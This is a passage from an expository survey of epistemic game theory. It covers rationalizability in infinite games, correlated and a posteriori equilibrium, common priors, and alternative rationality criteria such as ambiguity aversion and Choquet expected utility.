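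2. Given the first $k$ orders for both players, let $\delta_i^{k+1}(s)$ be the distribution of $\bigl(r,\delta_j^1(r),\dots,\delta_j^k(r)\bigr)$ when the opponent's strategy $r$ is drawn from $\mu_i(s)$.
3. These beliefs are coherent, so together they form a type $\tau_i(s)$ in the universal structure.

The type $\tau_i(s)$ is certain that an opponent who plays $r$ has type $\tau_j(r)$, so the matched pairs $(s,\tau_i(s))$ satisfy RCBR for the same reason as in the finite construction. The second step requires measurability, because without it the distribution may not exist.

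### Which games the theorem covers

The simplest case is a game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, such as one where firms choose quantities from closed intervals and small changes in quantity have small effects on profit. Zoble proves that RCBR then yields $S^\infty$ and that most of the differences from finite games disappear. Every belief has a best reply, never-best replies are strictly dominated, and comparing a strategy with all alternatives gives the same result as comparing it only with the surviving ones.

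Deletion in these games also needs no transfinite rounds. If $s$ survives every finite round, then for each $n$ it is a best reply to some belief $\mu_n$ with $\mu_n(S_{-i}^n)=1$. By compactness, some subsequence of these beliefs converges. The sets $S_{-i}^n$ are closed, so the limit gives probability one to each of them, and by continuity $s$ is a best reply to it. The argument fails in the game with even and odd numbers because the beliefs that justify 1 put probability one on larger and larger even numbers and have no limit.

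Arieli's *Rationalizability in continuous games* (2010) drops the compactness assumption and allows any Polish strategy sets, as long as the payoffs are bounded and continuous. Arieli proved that iterated deletion in these games ends at or before the first uncountable ordinal, and that this bound can't be lowered. Zoble reports that Arieli also showed that the surviving strategies are exactly those consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality (RCBR).

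The proof is harder when deletion continues past countably many rounds. With continuous payoffs, the strategies that survive any countable number of rounds form an analytic set, but an uncountable intersection of analytic sets need not be analytic. Zoble proves directly that the final set is analytic whenever the best-reply relation is. A theorem of Jankov and von Neumann then gives a universally measurable rule for choosing the beliefs.

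Zoble used this method to extend the result to some discontinuous payoffs. A function is of Baire class one if it is the limit, at each point, of a sequence of continuous functions. A space is locally compact if every point has a compact neighbourhood, as on the real line. Zoble proved that RCBR yields $S^\infty$ in every two-player game with bounded payoffs of Baire class one and locally compact Polish strategy sets. The price game is an example, because ever steeper continuous functions can approximate the jump in profit when one firm undercuts the other. RCBR therefore allows exactly the prices below 50.

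These conditions ensure that the best-reply relation is a Borel set. Zoble gives a payoff function only one step more complicated, a limit of functions of Baire class one, for which the relation is not Borel. To go further, he uses determinacy axioms that are not provable in standard set theory (ZFC). These axioms concern infinite games in which two players take turns choosing numbers and the resulting sequence decides who wins. A determinacy axiom says that if the set of winning sequences belongs to a certain class, one of the players has a plan that guarantees a win.

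Projective determinacy is the determinacy axiom for projective sets, which we get from Borel sets by taking finitely many projections and complements. If it holds, then on any Polish strategy sets RCBR yields $S^\infty$ for all bounded payoff functions that we can define from projective sets. Part of this axiom is enough for all bounded Borel payoffs, and Zoble's proof seems to need that part. He doesn't know whether there is a counterexample among the relations between strategies and beliefs that Borel payoffs can produce.

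### Justifying and challenging a strategy

Zoble also describes rationalizability as an infinite game between two imaginary players, a justifier and a challenger. The justifier must defend a strategy $s$ of the original game. She offers a belief to which $s$ is a best reply, together with a Borel set of the opponent's strategies that has probability one under that belief. The challenger picks a strategy from this set, and the justifier must defend it in the same way. She loses if she ever cannot offer such a belief, and wins if play continues forever.

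In Ann and Bob's 3 by 3 game, the justifier can defend U by being certain of L, then L by being certain of U, and so on. If she defends D, her belief must give R positive probability, so her set must include R. The challenger then picks R and wins, because no belief justifies R. In the game with even and odd numbers, the justifier always loses. She can make her defence of 1 last as many moves as she likes by starting with a large enough even number, but each later defence needs an earlier number, so after finitely many moves the challenger can make her defend 0.

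In ZFC, a strategy is rationalizable exactly when the justifier has a winning plan. If the strategy isn't rationalizable, the challenger can always pick a strategy from the justifier's set that was deleted in an earlier round. These round numbers fall with each move, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end, even if the deletion took uncountably many rounds.

If the justifier's winning plan is also suitably measurable, we can turn it into a type that satisfies RCBR. Her first belief becomes the type's first-order belief, and her planned answers to the challenges determine the type's beliefs about the opponent's beliefs. A strategy can therefore be rationalizable but inconsistent with RCBR only if none of the justifier's winning plans is suitably measurable.

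### Where the theorem fails

The game with the set $A$ is a counterexample in ZFC, because the axiom of choice implies that sets like $A$ exist. Its payoffs are very irregular, since they depend on whether a player's number belongs to $A$. Zoble shows that, under the continuum hypothesis, the theorem can fail even when the best-reply relation is universally measurable.

In this counterexample, 0 is a best reply only to the uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. Every other number $x$ in this range is a best reply only if the player is certain that the other player will choose $\varphi(x)$. All of these numbers are rationalizable. If Ann chooses 0 and believes that Bob is rational, she must assign probability one to the pairs $(x,\varphi(x))$, with $x$ uniformly distributed.

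Zoble chooses $\varphi$ so that no such belief exists. A set is meagre if it is a countable union of sets that are not dense in any interval. Under the continuum hypothesis, we can list the meagre Borel sets, and the numbers $x$, so that each item has only countably many before it. We then choose each $\varphi(x)$ outside all the meagre sets that come before $x$ in the lists. Each meagre set then contains $\varphi(x)$ for only countably many $x$. Every distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 gives probability one to some meagre set. Ann's belief would therefore give probability one to a countable set of pairs, so $x$ could not be uniformly distributed.

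The theorem can hold for all bounded payoffs on Polish strategy sets only if every set of real numbers is measurable, which contradicts the axiom of choice. Zoble proves that, in a weaker set theory that allows only a sequence of choices made one after another, the general theorem is equiconsistent with the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, so if either assumption is free of contradiction, so is the other. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size of set that can't be reached from smaller sizes by forming power sets or unions. ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that one exists. Zoble (2026), in *Universally Measurable Sets and Correlated Equilibria*, finds a similar dependence on set theory for correlated equilibrium.

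We can avoid measurability by giving up probabilities. *The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games* (Apt and Zvesper, 2010) describes a player's beliefs by the set of states she considers possible. Rationality could then mean, for example, that her strategy is a best reply to at least one strategy profile she considers possible. For any such monotonic criterion, players who are rational and commonly believe that they are rational choose only strategies that survive transfinite deletion, and some model yields all of these strategies. This result holds in every game, but the models no longer represent how likely a player thinks each possibility is.

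### What this means in applications

Finite games raise none of these problems. In many applied models with infinitely many strategies, players choose prices, quantities or dates from intervals, and payoffs are continuous or jump only at ties and thresholds. If such a model has two players and bounded payoffs, Arieli's or Zoble's theorem usually covers it without extra axioms. An economist is unlikely to meet payoffs like those in the two counterexamples, which depend on a non-measurable set or on a list of uncountably many sets.

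The other difficulties are more likely to matter, since they already appear in games where players name numbers or set prices. When strategy sets are not compact or payoffs are not continuous, an analyst who deletes only dominated strategies may keep some that no belief justifies. The same can happen if the analyst stops after the finite rounds of deletion, or compares strategies only with those that have survived so far.

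## From common belief in rationality to equilibrium

Brandenburger and Dekel's main result is that in finite games, correlated rationalizability is equivalent to an equilibrium concept, even though it lets players be wrong about one another's choices. In this concept, a posteriori equilibrium, players know how the others' choices depend on their signals but may disagree about how likely the signals are. Stronger equilibrium concepts limit this disagreement, and each needs an assumption beyond rationality and common belief in rationality (RCBR).

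### Equilibrium with different priors

Suppose each player receives a private signal before choosing a strategy. Let $\Omega$ be a finite set of states. Each player $i$ has a prior probability distribution $P_i$ over $\Omega$ and a partition of $\Omega$ into cells. From her signal, she learns which cell contains the true state. Her plan $f_i:\Omega\to S_i$ assigns a strategy to every state and is constant on each cell, since she can't distinguish between states in the same cell.

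The plans form a subjective correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative plan $g_i$,

$$\sum_{\omega}P_i(\omega)\,u_i(f_i(\omega),f_{-i}(\omega))\ \ge\ \sum_{\omega}P_i(\omega)\,u_i(g_i(\omega),f_{-i}(\omega)).$$

If all the priors are the same, it is an objective correlated equilibrium.

This condition does not restrict what a player does after a signal to which she assigned probability zero. Brandenburger and Dekel use the following game to show why that matters.

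| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **D** | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |

There are two states, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$. Row learns the state, and Column learns nothing. Row's prior assigns probability one to $\omega_1$, while Column thinks the states are equally likely. Row plans to play U in $\omega_1$ and D in $\omega_2$, and Column plans to play L. Column expects 2 from L and 1.5 from R, so his plan is optimal. Row's plan is also optimal, because she is certain she will never have to play D. But U strictly dominates D, so Column's choice of L depends on his expecting Row to play irrationally in $\omega_2$, which only he considers possible.

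A posteriori equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, rules this out. It requires the model to specify a conditional belief $P_i(\cdot\mid H)$ for every cell $H$, even one with prior probability zero. This belief must give probability one to $H$, and the strategy that player $i$ chooses on $H$ must be a best reply to it. In the example, Row must play U in both states, so Column must play R. U and R are also the only correlated rationalizable strategies.

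Some authors include the stronger requirement in their definition of subjective correlated equilibrium. Dekel and Siniscalchi do, which is why they can link that concept directly to RCBR.

### The mediator construction

In any finite game, the strategies that players use in a posteriori equilibria are exactly those in $S^\infty$.

Players in an a posteriori equilibrium never use strategies outside $S^\infty$. To see this, let $A_i$ be the set of strategies that player $i$ uses in at least one state. Each $s_i\in A_i$ is a best reply to player $i$'s conditional belief in some state. That belief gives probability one to $A_{-i}$, because the other players never use anything else. So $A$ is a best-reply set and therefore lies inside $S^\infty$.

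For the converse, imagine a mediator who selects a profile from $S^\infty$ and privately recommends to each player her own part of it. Every $s_i\in S_i^\infty$ is a best reply to some belief $\mu_{s_i}$ about the others' strategies in $S_{-i}^\infty$. Let this be what player $i$ believes about the other recommendations when the mediator recommends $s_i$:

$$P_i(s_{-i}\mid s_i)=\mu_{s_i}(s_{-i}).$$

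Whichever recommendation a player receives, following it is optimal if she expects the others to follow theirs. This single equilibrium therefore uses every strategy in $S^\infty$. The players need not agree about how the mediator selects profiles, and the proof does not depend on how he actually selects them.

In Bernheim's game from the first section, the mediator could limit its recommendations to the four corners and pair each one with the belief that justifies it in the circle of reasons described there. Each player would then always expect a payoff of 7, although the two players' payoffs in every corner add up to only 7. With other beliefs, any pair of expected payoffs, each between 2 and 7, is possible.

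The equilibrium condition adds no restriction to rationalizability because it only requires players to know which strategy each signal leads to. They can still be as wrong about the signals as rationalizability allows them to be about strategies. Dekel and Siniscalchi describe this as shifting the mistakes from the opponents' strategies to the correlating device.

Brandenburger and Dekel prove a similar equivalence for independent rationalizability. That result also requires each player to treat the others' signals as independent of one another after every signal she might receive, including signals with prior probability zero.

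### What a common prior adds

The corner example fails if Row and Column have the same prior. In Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, the main theorem states that if players have a common prior and are rational in every state, the distribution of their choices is an objective correlated equilibrium. Such a distribution $p$ satisfies

$$\sum_{s_{-i}}p(s_i,s_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(s_i,s_{-i})-u_i(t_i,s_{-i})\bigr]\ \ge\ 0$$

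for every player $i$, every recommendation $s_i$ and every alternative $t_i$.

A player may choose $s_i$ after several different signals, and it is a best reply to her belief after each of them. If she knew only that her recommendation was $s_i$, her belief would be a weighted average of those beliefs. Since $s_i$ is a best reply to each of them, it is also a best reply to their average, which proves the inequality.

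In Bernheim's game, these inequalities leave only the Nash equilibrium (M, C). Row will follow a recommendation of T rather than switch to M only if $2p(T,L)\ge 2p(T,C)+5p(T,R)$, so (T, L) must be at least 2.5 times as likely as (T, R). Column must prefer R to C when told R, so (T, R) must be at least 2.5 times as likely as (B, R). Similarly, (B, R) must be at least 2.5 times as likely as (B, L), and (B, L) at least 2.5 times as likely as (T, L). All four corners therefore have probability zero, and the same inequalities then rule out every remaining cell except (M, C). The cycle of reasons that makes T, B, L and R rationalizable can't continue when both players must assign the same probabilities to the corners.

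A common prior doesn't always lead to a Nash equilibrium. Aumann illustrates this with the game of chicken:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator chooses each cell except (Bottom, Right) with probability one third. If he recommends Top to Row, she thinks Left and Right are equally likely, so Top is worth 4 and Bottom 3.5. If he recommends Bottom, she knows that Column will play Left, so Bottom is worth 7 and Top 6. The same reasoning applies to Column. Each player's expected payoff is 5, for a total of 10, whereas the total in any Nash equilibrium is at most $9\tfrac13$.

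Aumann uses a zero-sum game to show how much is lost without a common prior. The game's only optimal strategies guarantee the row player a payoff of 1. But with different priors, the game has a subjective correlated equilibrium in which neither player uses those strategies and both expect to win 3. He takes such results as a sign that the concept hides the conflict of interest that game theory is meant to analyse.

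Aumann's main argument for a common prior is that probabilities should depend on information. Tastes are personal, but people criticise one another for wishful thinking and ask experts for probability estimates. On this view, two people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He interprets "information" broadly enough to include upbringing and genetic makeup, which makes the assumption easier to accept but harder to test. The assumption is separate from rationality as the earlier sections define it, since two players with different priors can each maximise expected utility.

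### Conditions for Nash equilibrium

Brandenburger and Dekel start again from a posteriori equilibrium and add three conditions that lead to Nash equilibrium payoffs:

- Concordant priors: any two players agree on the probability of every signal that a third might receive.
- Conditional independence: after every signal, a player treats the other players' signals as independent of one another.
- Informational independence: a player's beliefs about the others' signals are the same whatever signal she receives.

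Under these conditions, all players other than $j$ share one belief $\sigma_j$ about $j$'s choice, and their beliefs about several players are products of these individual beliefs. Since $j$'s own signal never changes her beliefs, every strategy she uses is a best reply to the same $\sigma_{-j}$. Each $\sigma_j$ gives positive probability only to strategies that $j$ uses, so the distributions $\sigma_j$ form a Nash equilibrium. With two players, the first two conditions hold automatically, but informational independence can still fail. It fails in the correlated equilibrium in chicken because Row is unsure of Column's choice when told Top but certain of it when told Bottom.

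Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for two players gives conditions for Nash equilibrium that include neither a common prior nor common belief in rationality. In Dekel and Siniscalchi's version, suppose Ann's belief about Bob's choice is $\varphi_a$ and Bob's belief about Ann's choice is $\varphi_b$. Suppose each also believes that the other is rational and has the belief just described. Then $(\varphi_b,\varphi_a)$, read as a pair of mixed strategies, is a Nash equilibrium. Any strategy that Ann thinks Bob might choose must be a best reply to $\varphi_b$, since she is certain that he is rational and that $\varphi_b$ is his belief. The same holds with the players exchanged.

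The theorem concerns players' beliefs, not their choices. In matching pennies, for example, each player can hold the equilibrium belief that the other is equally likely to play heads or tails, and still play heads.

With three or more players, they must also hold the same beliefs about each opponent's choice and treat the opponents' choices as independent. Aumann and Brandenburger derived both properties from a common prior and common knowledge of what everyone believes about play. Dekel and Siniscalchi see these results mainly as evidence of how much Nash equilibrium requires. Even in the two-player theorem, each player must be certain of the exact probabilities the other assigns.

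### Probabilities for one's own choices

Aumann includes each player's choice in the description of a state, so his common prior assigns probabilities to what Row herself will do. Row's own choice can then be evidence about Column's, which may seem odd. Aumann replies that the model describes the situation from an outside observer's viewpoint. Row learns from the information that leads her to make her choice, not from the choice itself.

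In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) distinguished two ways to interpret the model and argued that neither supports Aumann's claim that equilibrium is an "unavoidable consequence" of the Bayesian view. If the states merely represent the players' belief hierarchies, no one held the prior at an earlier stage, so an assumption about it has no clear meaning. If the players did hold the prior at an earlier stage, they must have had beliefs about their own future actions, which Gul considered problematic and un-Bayesian. In his reply the same year, quoted in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Aumann restated the principle that differences in probabilities should come only from differences in information.

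Dekel and Gul also pointed out that a good reason to assume a commonly known model may not justify assuming that players have a prior over its states. In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) responded to the problem of the missing earlier stage by characterising two local versions of the assumption. This helps clarify what a common prior means in general, but a further difficulty arises when the prior covers choices.

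Dekel and Siniscalchi's type structures leave out beliefs about one's own strategy. In such a structure, a common prior is a distribution over everyone's strategies and types that yields each type's beliefs when we condition on that type. They show, with an example adapted from Brandenburger and Dekel, that this kind of common prior and RCBR don't guarantee a correlated equilibrium. The game is again Bernheim's. Row has types $r$ and $r'$, Column has types $c$ and $c'$, and the prior is:

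| Row's strategy and type | Column's strategy and type | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $(T,r)$ | $(C,c')$ | 1/4 |
| $(M,r)$ | $(L,c)$ | 1/4 |
| $(M,r')$ | $(R,c')$ | 1/4 |
| $(B,r')$ | $(C,c)$ | 1/4 |

Type $r$ thinks L and C are equally likely, so T and M are both best replies. Every other choice in the table is also a best reply, and RCBR holds throughout. But the only objective correlated equilibrium, (M, C), never occurs. According to the prior, whenever type $r$ plays T, Column plays C and she gets 0. She doesn't take this into account, because she has the same belief about Column whether she plays T or M.

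An outside observer who holds this prior could profit from the connection. Suppose he pays 1 to Row if the players choose (T, L), (M, C) or (B, R), and she pays him 1/2 if they choose any of the four profiles in the table. The observer is certain he will receive 1/2. Row also expects to gain, since by choosing T or M as type $r$ she has an even chance of winning 1 or losing 1/2. Both can expect to win despite their common prior because Row controls part of what the bet is about. A common prior would rule out such a bet on something neither side controls, such as the weather.

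Dekel and Siniscalchi therefore add Condition AI, for "Aumann Independence". Once we condition the prior $\mu$ on a player's type, also conditioning on her strategy must make no difference to the probabilities of what the others do and believe:

$$\mu(E_{-i}\mid s_i,t_i)=\mu(E_{-i}\mid s_i',t_i)$$

for every event $E_{-i}$ about the others and any two strategies that have positive probability with $t_i$. With this condition, a common prior and RCBR do yield an objective correlated equilibrium, provided that the prior doesn't mix in unrelated situations that the players themselves rule out. Aumann's model satisfies the condition automatically, because his players' beliefs come from conditioning on their strategy as well. Dekel and Siniscalchi need it for Aumann and Brandenburger's derivation with three or more players too.

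They conjectured that one could express Condition AI as the absence of certain bets, and Guarino and Tsakas (2021) proved this for two players in *Common priors under endogenous uncertainty*. Their bets give each type the same expected gain whatever strategy she chooses, so betting doesn't affect how she plays. If a type structure has a common prior, at least one of its common priors satisfies Condition AI if and only if the players can't agree on such a bet with each other. When at least one satisfies it, all of them do if and only if the players also can't agree on such a bet with an outside observer.

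The distinction matters because the same beliefs can fit several priors. Suppose Ann and Bob have one type each, and each thinks the other's two strategies are equally likely. The prior could give probability 1/4 to each of the four profiles, or 1/2 to (U, L) and 1/2 to (D, R). Only the first prior satisfies Condition AI. An analyst who chose the second would add a correlation that neither player believes in.

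### Two definitions in infinite games

Objective correlated equilibrium has two natural definitions, based on conditions that Zoble (2026) calls deviation stability and conditional rationality. Deviation stability requires that no player can raise her overall expected payoff by using a rule for replacing her recommendations. Conditional rationality requires that, with probability one, each player's recommendation is a best reply to her belief after she receives it. The two conditions are equivalent in finite games because, if a recommendation with positive probability isn't a best reply, replacing just that one raises the player's overall expected payoff.

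With infinitely many strategies, each recommendation may have probability zero. To gain on average, a player must improve on many recommendations at once, and her rule for doing so must be measurable for its expected payoff to exist. Zoble proves that the conditions still agree for bounded Borel payoffs in two-player games. For analytically measurable payoffs, a somewhat larger class, standard set theory (ZFC) can't settle whether they always agree.

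His counterexample assumes the axiom of constructibility, which limits the sets that exist to those we can build up in a definite way. It uses a function $\varphi$ so irregular that any Borel rule has probability zero of giving the value $\varphi(x)$ for a random sequence $x$ of coin tosses. The mediator generates $x$ and recommends that player 2 choose it and that player 1 guess it. Player 2 always gets 0. Player 1 gets 0 for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, but she has two alternatives:

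- She can make a cheaper guess, which loses only 1/2 if it is wrong.
- She can try to name $\varphi(x)$, which pays 1 if she succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Following the mediator's recommendation yields 0, and no Borel rule does better on average, so the recommendations are deviation-stable. But the original guess is never a best reply, because the cheaper guess is better if player 1 has any doubt about $x$, and naming $\varphi(x)$ is better if she is certain of $x$. Players who obey the mediator therefore choose, with probability one, a profile inconsistent with RCBR.

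Conditional rationality doesn't allow this. Zoble proves that a distribution over strategies is conditionally rational exactly when it is the strategy part of a common prior that gives probability one to states with RCBR. He builds such a prior by giving each recommended strategy a type with the appropriate belief, as in the construction for best-reply sets. The converse uses the same averaging argument as Aumann's theorem. Zoble's definition of a common prior conditions on strategies as well as types, so it already includes the independence that Dekel and Siniscalchi have to add. He concludes that conditional rationality is the better definition of correlated equilibrium, although in applications with Borel payoffs the choice makes no difference.

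### Inheritance in place of common knowledge

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, derive rationalizability in finite two-player games without assuming that the players know or believe anything about each other's rationality. They consider rules that select "plausible" strategies in a game and in every smaller game that results from removing strategies. For any non-empty sets $A\subseteq S_1$ and $B\subseteq S_2$, a rule $f$ selects a non-empty subset of each. The rule satisfies inheritance if

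$$f(A,B)\subseteq(A',B')\subseteq(A,B)\quad\text{implies}\quad f(A,B)\subseteq f(A',B'),$$

where the inclusions apply to each player's set separately. In words, plausible strategies remain plausible when we remove only implausible ones.

Suppose the rule also never selects a strictly dominated strategy. In Ann and Bob's 3 by 3 game, R is dominated, so it is implausible. If D were plausible, inheritance would keep it plausible in the game without R, but D is dominated there. So D is implausible too. The same argument applies to every round of deletion, so any such rule selects only rationalizable strategies. The rule that selects all rationalizable strategies satisfies both conditions, so it is the largest such rule.

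This removes common knowledge of rationality from the assumptions, but inheritance plays a similar role. To reject D, we judge it in a game where Bob can't play R and then apply that judgment to a game where he can. If Ann suspected that Bob might play R anyway, she would have reason to reject inheritance. Brandl and Brandt interpret inheritance as something the players mutually understand.

They also consider a stronger form of rationality, in which all of a player's plausible strategies must be best replies to the same belief, whereas rationalizability allows a different belief for each strategy. In Bernheim's game, T and B can't both be best replies to a belief that Column may play L or R, because M is then better than at least one of them. A rule that satisfies inheritance and the stronger condition selects only M and C in this game. More generally, if players use all their best replies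 in every Nash equilibrium of a game and its smaller versions, such a rule selects the strategies used in some Nash equilibrium.

Some games have no such rule, even though they have a unique Nash equilibrium, because different larger games that contain the same smaller game can impose incompatible requirements on it. Almost all zero-sum games, however, have exactly one such rule, and it selects the strategies that the players use in the unique equilibrium. The argument for Nash equilibrium doesn't extend directly to games with three or more players, where it would need the same agreement and independence conditions as Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem.

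## Replacing expected-utility maximisation or certainty

The equilibrium concepts in the previous section add assumptions to rationality and common belief in rationality (RCBR). We can also keep the common-belief framework but change what counts as rational or how certain players are of each other's rationality. A player may care mainly about the worst possible outcome, accept small losses, or be only 95 per cent sure that the others are rational.

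In this game, Ann picks a row and Bob a column:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **c** | 1, 1 | 1, 10 |

For Ann, a is a bet on L, b is a bet on R, and c pays 1 either way. An expected-utility maximiser never chooses c, because at least one of L and R has probability at least one half, and the bet on it is worth at least 1.5. Ordinary deletion therefore removes c in the first round. Bob then has no reason to play R, so the second round removes R and the third removes b, leaving only (a, L). But if c is an acceptable choice for Ann, R is Bob's best reply to it and b is Ann's best reply to R, so all six profiles survive.

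### Any relation between strategies and beliefs

For each player $i$, let $K_i\subseteq S_i\times\Delta(S_{-i})$ be a relation that lists which strategies are acceptable under which beliefs about play. "Is a best reply to" is one such relation. Every other relation has its own deletion operator and its own rationality event:

$$\rho_i^K(X)=\{s_i:(s_i,\mu)\in K_i\text{ for some }\mu\in\Delta(X_{-i})\},\qquad R_i^K=\{(s_i,t_i):(s_i,\operatorname{marg}_{S_{-i}}\beta_i(t_i))\in K_i\}.$$

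Zoble states the theorem in this general form. In a finite game, the earlier proof still works if we replace "a best reply to" with "acceptable under". In any type structure, players who satisfy $R^K$ and common belief in $R^K$ choose only strategies that survive deletion with $\rho^K$, and some finite structure yields all of those strategies.

The argument uses monotonicity and conjunction of belief, but not payoffs. It requires that acceptability depend only on a player's strategy and her own belief about play. An analogous theorem therefore holds for a rule of always choosing the worst reply. The theorem shows what follows if everyone meets a criterion and commonly believes that everyone does, but not whether the criterion is sensible.

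A more permissive criterion therefore never leads to a smaller prediction. If $K_i\subseteq K_i'$ for every player $i$, then $\rho^K(X)\subseteq\rho^{K'}(X)$ for every $X$, so whatever survives a round under $K$ also survives it under $K'$.

### Monotonic criteria

In Apt and Zvesper's model without probabilities, a criterion determines which of a player's strategies are acceptable given the set $G$ of opponents' strategies that she considers possible. They call it monotonic if a strategy that is acceptable given $G$ remains acceptable given any larger set. Their proof that players choose only surviving strategies requires monotonicity at one step. In states where everyone meets the criterion and commonly believes that everyone does, each player's choice is acceptable given the strategies she considers possible. Those are only some of the strategies that her opponents use in such states,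 but by monotonicity her choice is also acceptable given all of them.

Suppose instead that a player must maximise her lowest payoff over exactly the set $G$. If Ann considers both L and R possible, only c is acceptable, because it guarantees 1 and each bet guarantees 0. If she considers only L possible, only a is acceptable. The criterion is therefore not monotonic, and the theorem fails. The first round deletes a and b for Ann and R for Bob, and the second deletes c, leaving Ann with no strategies. Yet if Ann and Bob play (a, L) and each is certain of the other's choice, both meet the criterion, and this can be common knowledge. Apt and Zvesper prove that the theorem fails in this way whenever some deleted profile would be acceptable to players who are certain of it, and that weak dominance is another example.

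The word "some" in the definition of $\rho^K$ prevents this, because it makes $\rho^K$ monotonic in the same way as $\rho$. Monotonicity holds for point, independent and correlated beliefs, but Apt notes that it fails if beliefs must give positive probability to every remaining strategy.

### When players know only how others rank outcomes

Ordinary rationalizability assumes that players know one another's utilities, including their attitudes to risk. *Pure Strategy Dominance* (Börgers 1993) assumes only that they know how each player ranks the outcomes. Suppose Ann's payoffs are amounts of money, and 0, 1 and 3 have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 for her. If she thinks L and R are equally likely, c has an expected utility of 0.8 and each bet has 0.5. More generally, if the utility of 0 is set to zero, c is a best choice under some belief when the utility of 1 is at least half that of 3.

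The rationality event now contains the strategy-type pairs in which the strategy maximises expected utility, given the type's belief, for some utility function that increases with the payoff. Börgers found an exact test for whether a strategy can meet this condition under some belief. A strategy $s$ fails if, for every non-empty set of opponents' profiles, some pure strategy does at least as well as $s$ on the whole set and better somewhere in it. The pure strategy may differ from one set to another. The strategy c passes because neither bet does at least as well as c against both L and R.

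This is a little stricter than asking whether one pure strategy strictly dominates $s$. If Ann had another strategy, d, that paid 2 against L and 0 against R, no pure strategy would strictly dominate it, since a only ties with it against R. But d would fail Börgers's test, because Ann prefers a if she gives L any positive probability and b if she is certain of R.

Epstein (1997), in *Preference, Rationalizability and Equilibrium*, found the preferences that correspond to the looser test. He assumed only that a player prefers one strategy to another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Under that assumption, a strategy is optimal for some preference exactly when no pure strategy strictly dominates it. For example, d is optimal if Ann ranks strategies by the most they could fall short of d. Strategy a never falls short, but it ties with d against R, so its largest shortfall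 is zero, the same as d's. She is therefore willing to choose d.

Epstein proved the theorem for a class of preferences in finite two-player games. His types hold preferences rather than probability distributions, and a type believes an event if payoffs outside the event don't affect its preferences. For each suitable model of preference, the strategies consistent with common belief in that kind of rationality are those that survive the corresponding deletion. He also extended Brandenburger and Dekel's equivalence with a posteriori equilibrium to these preferences.

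In experiments on the Allais paradox, people who know the probabilities choose between lotteries in ways that expected utility can't explain, whatever the utility function. Epstein allowed for such choices by considering all preferences that still rest on a probability distribution and always favour a better distribution of payoffs. These preferences justify exactly the same strategies as Börgers's criterion, so an observer who sees only which strategies are rationalizable couldn't tell the two models apart.

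In Epstein's framework, the order of deletion never affects the result. He suggested that if a deletion procedure's result does depend on the order, this counts against the claim that common knowledge of rationality supports the procedure.

### Players who dislike ambiguity

Ann may be unable to settle on a probability for L, a kind of uncertainty that decision theorists call ambiguity. In the multiple-priors model, she considers a set of distributions and judges each strategy by its lowest expected payoff over the set. If she thinks the probability of L could be anything from $\underline p$ to $\overline p$, then a is worth $3\underline p$, b is worth $3(1-\overline p)$ and c is worth 1. So c is her best choice if $\underline p\le 1/3$ and $\overline p\ge 2/3$.

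Each type now has a set of distributions over the other player's strategies and types. A strategy-type pair is in the rationality event if the strategy maximises the worst-case expected payoff over the type's set. A type believes an event if every distribution in its set gives the event probability one, so a type that believes two events also believes their conjunction. The procedure deletes strategies that don't maximise worst-case expected payoff for any set of distributions, and Epstein's theorem applies.

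He also gave a dominance test. A strategy $s^*$ is never optimal if there are non-negative weights $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_s$ on the player's other strategies, with $\sum_s\alpha_s=\sum_s\beta_s=1$, such that

$$\sum_{s\neq s^*}\ \min_{s_{-i}}\bigl[\alpha_s u_i(s,s_{-i})-\beta_s u_i(s^*,s_{-i})\bigr]>0.$$

Ordinary dominance by a mixed strategy adds up the terms before taking the minimum. A fair coin toss between a and b then gives 1.5 against both L and R, which beats c. Epstein's test takes the minimum of each term first, at R for a and at L for b, so the bets contribute nothing and the sum is −1 whatever the weights.

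The result depends on whether Ann can hedge by tossing the coin. If she evaluates the toss by its average payoff against each of Bob's choices, it guarantees her 1.5 and she rejects c. According to Epstein, Klibanoff showed that if players can use mixed strategies in this way, rationalizability with multiple priors again coincides with ordinary repeated dominance. But Ann might imagine the coin landing first. Whichever bet it selects has a worst case of 0, so the toss is no better than the bets. Epstein excluded mixed strategies partly because aversion to ambiguity doesn't determine which of these views a player takes.

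The model also allows any amount of ambiguity, which may be too permissive. Epstein therefore considered sets of the form

$$\{(1-\varepsilon)p^*+\varepsilon p:\ p\in C\},$$

where $p^*$ is a benchmark distribution, $C$ is a closed and convex set of distributions, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far the player departs from the benchmark. If $p^*$ gives L and R equal probability and $C$ contains every distribution, each bet is worth $1.5(1-\varepsilon)$. c is then optimal once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/3. No other choice of $p^*$ and $C$ justifies c with a smaller $\varepsilon$, so below 1/3 the prediction is (a, L), as for expected utility.

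#### Beliefs that don't add up

Dominiak and Schipper (2019), in *Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes*, use a model that can represent a liking for ambiguity as well as a dislike of it. A capacity $v$ gives each event a number between 0 and 1. Larger events never get smaller numbers, and the certain event gets 1, but the numbers for L and R need not add up to 1. To evaluate a strategy, list its payoffs from highest to lowest, $x_1>x_2>\dots>x_n$, and let $E_k$ be the event that it pays $x_k$. Its Choquet expected payoff is

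$$\sum_{k=1}^n x_k\bigl[v(E_1\cup\dots\cup E_k)-v(E_1\cup\dots\cup E_{k-1})\bigr].$$

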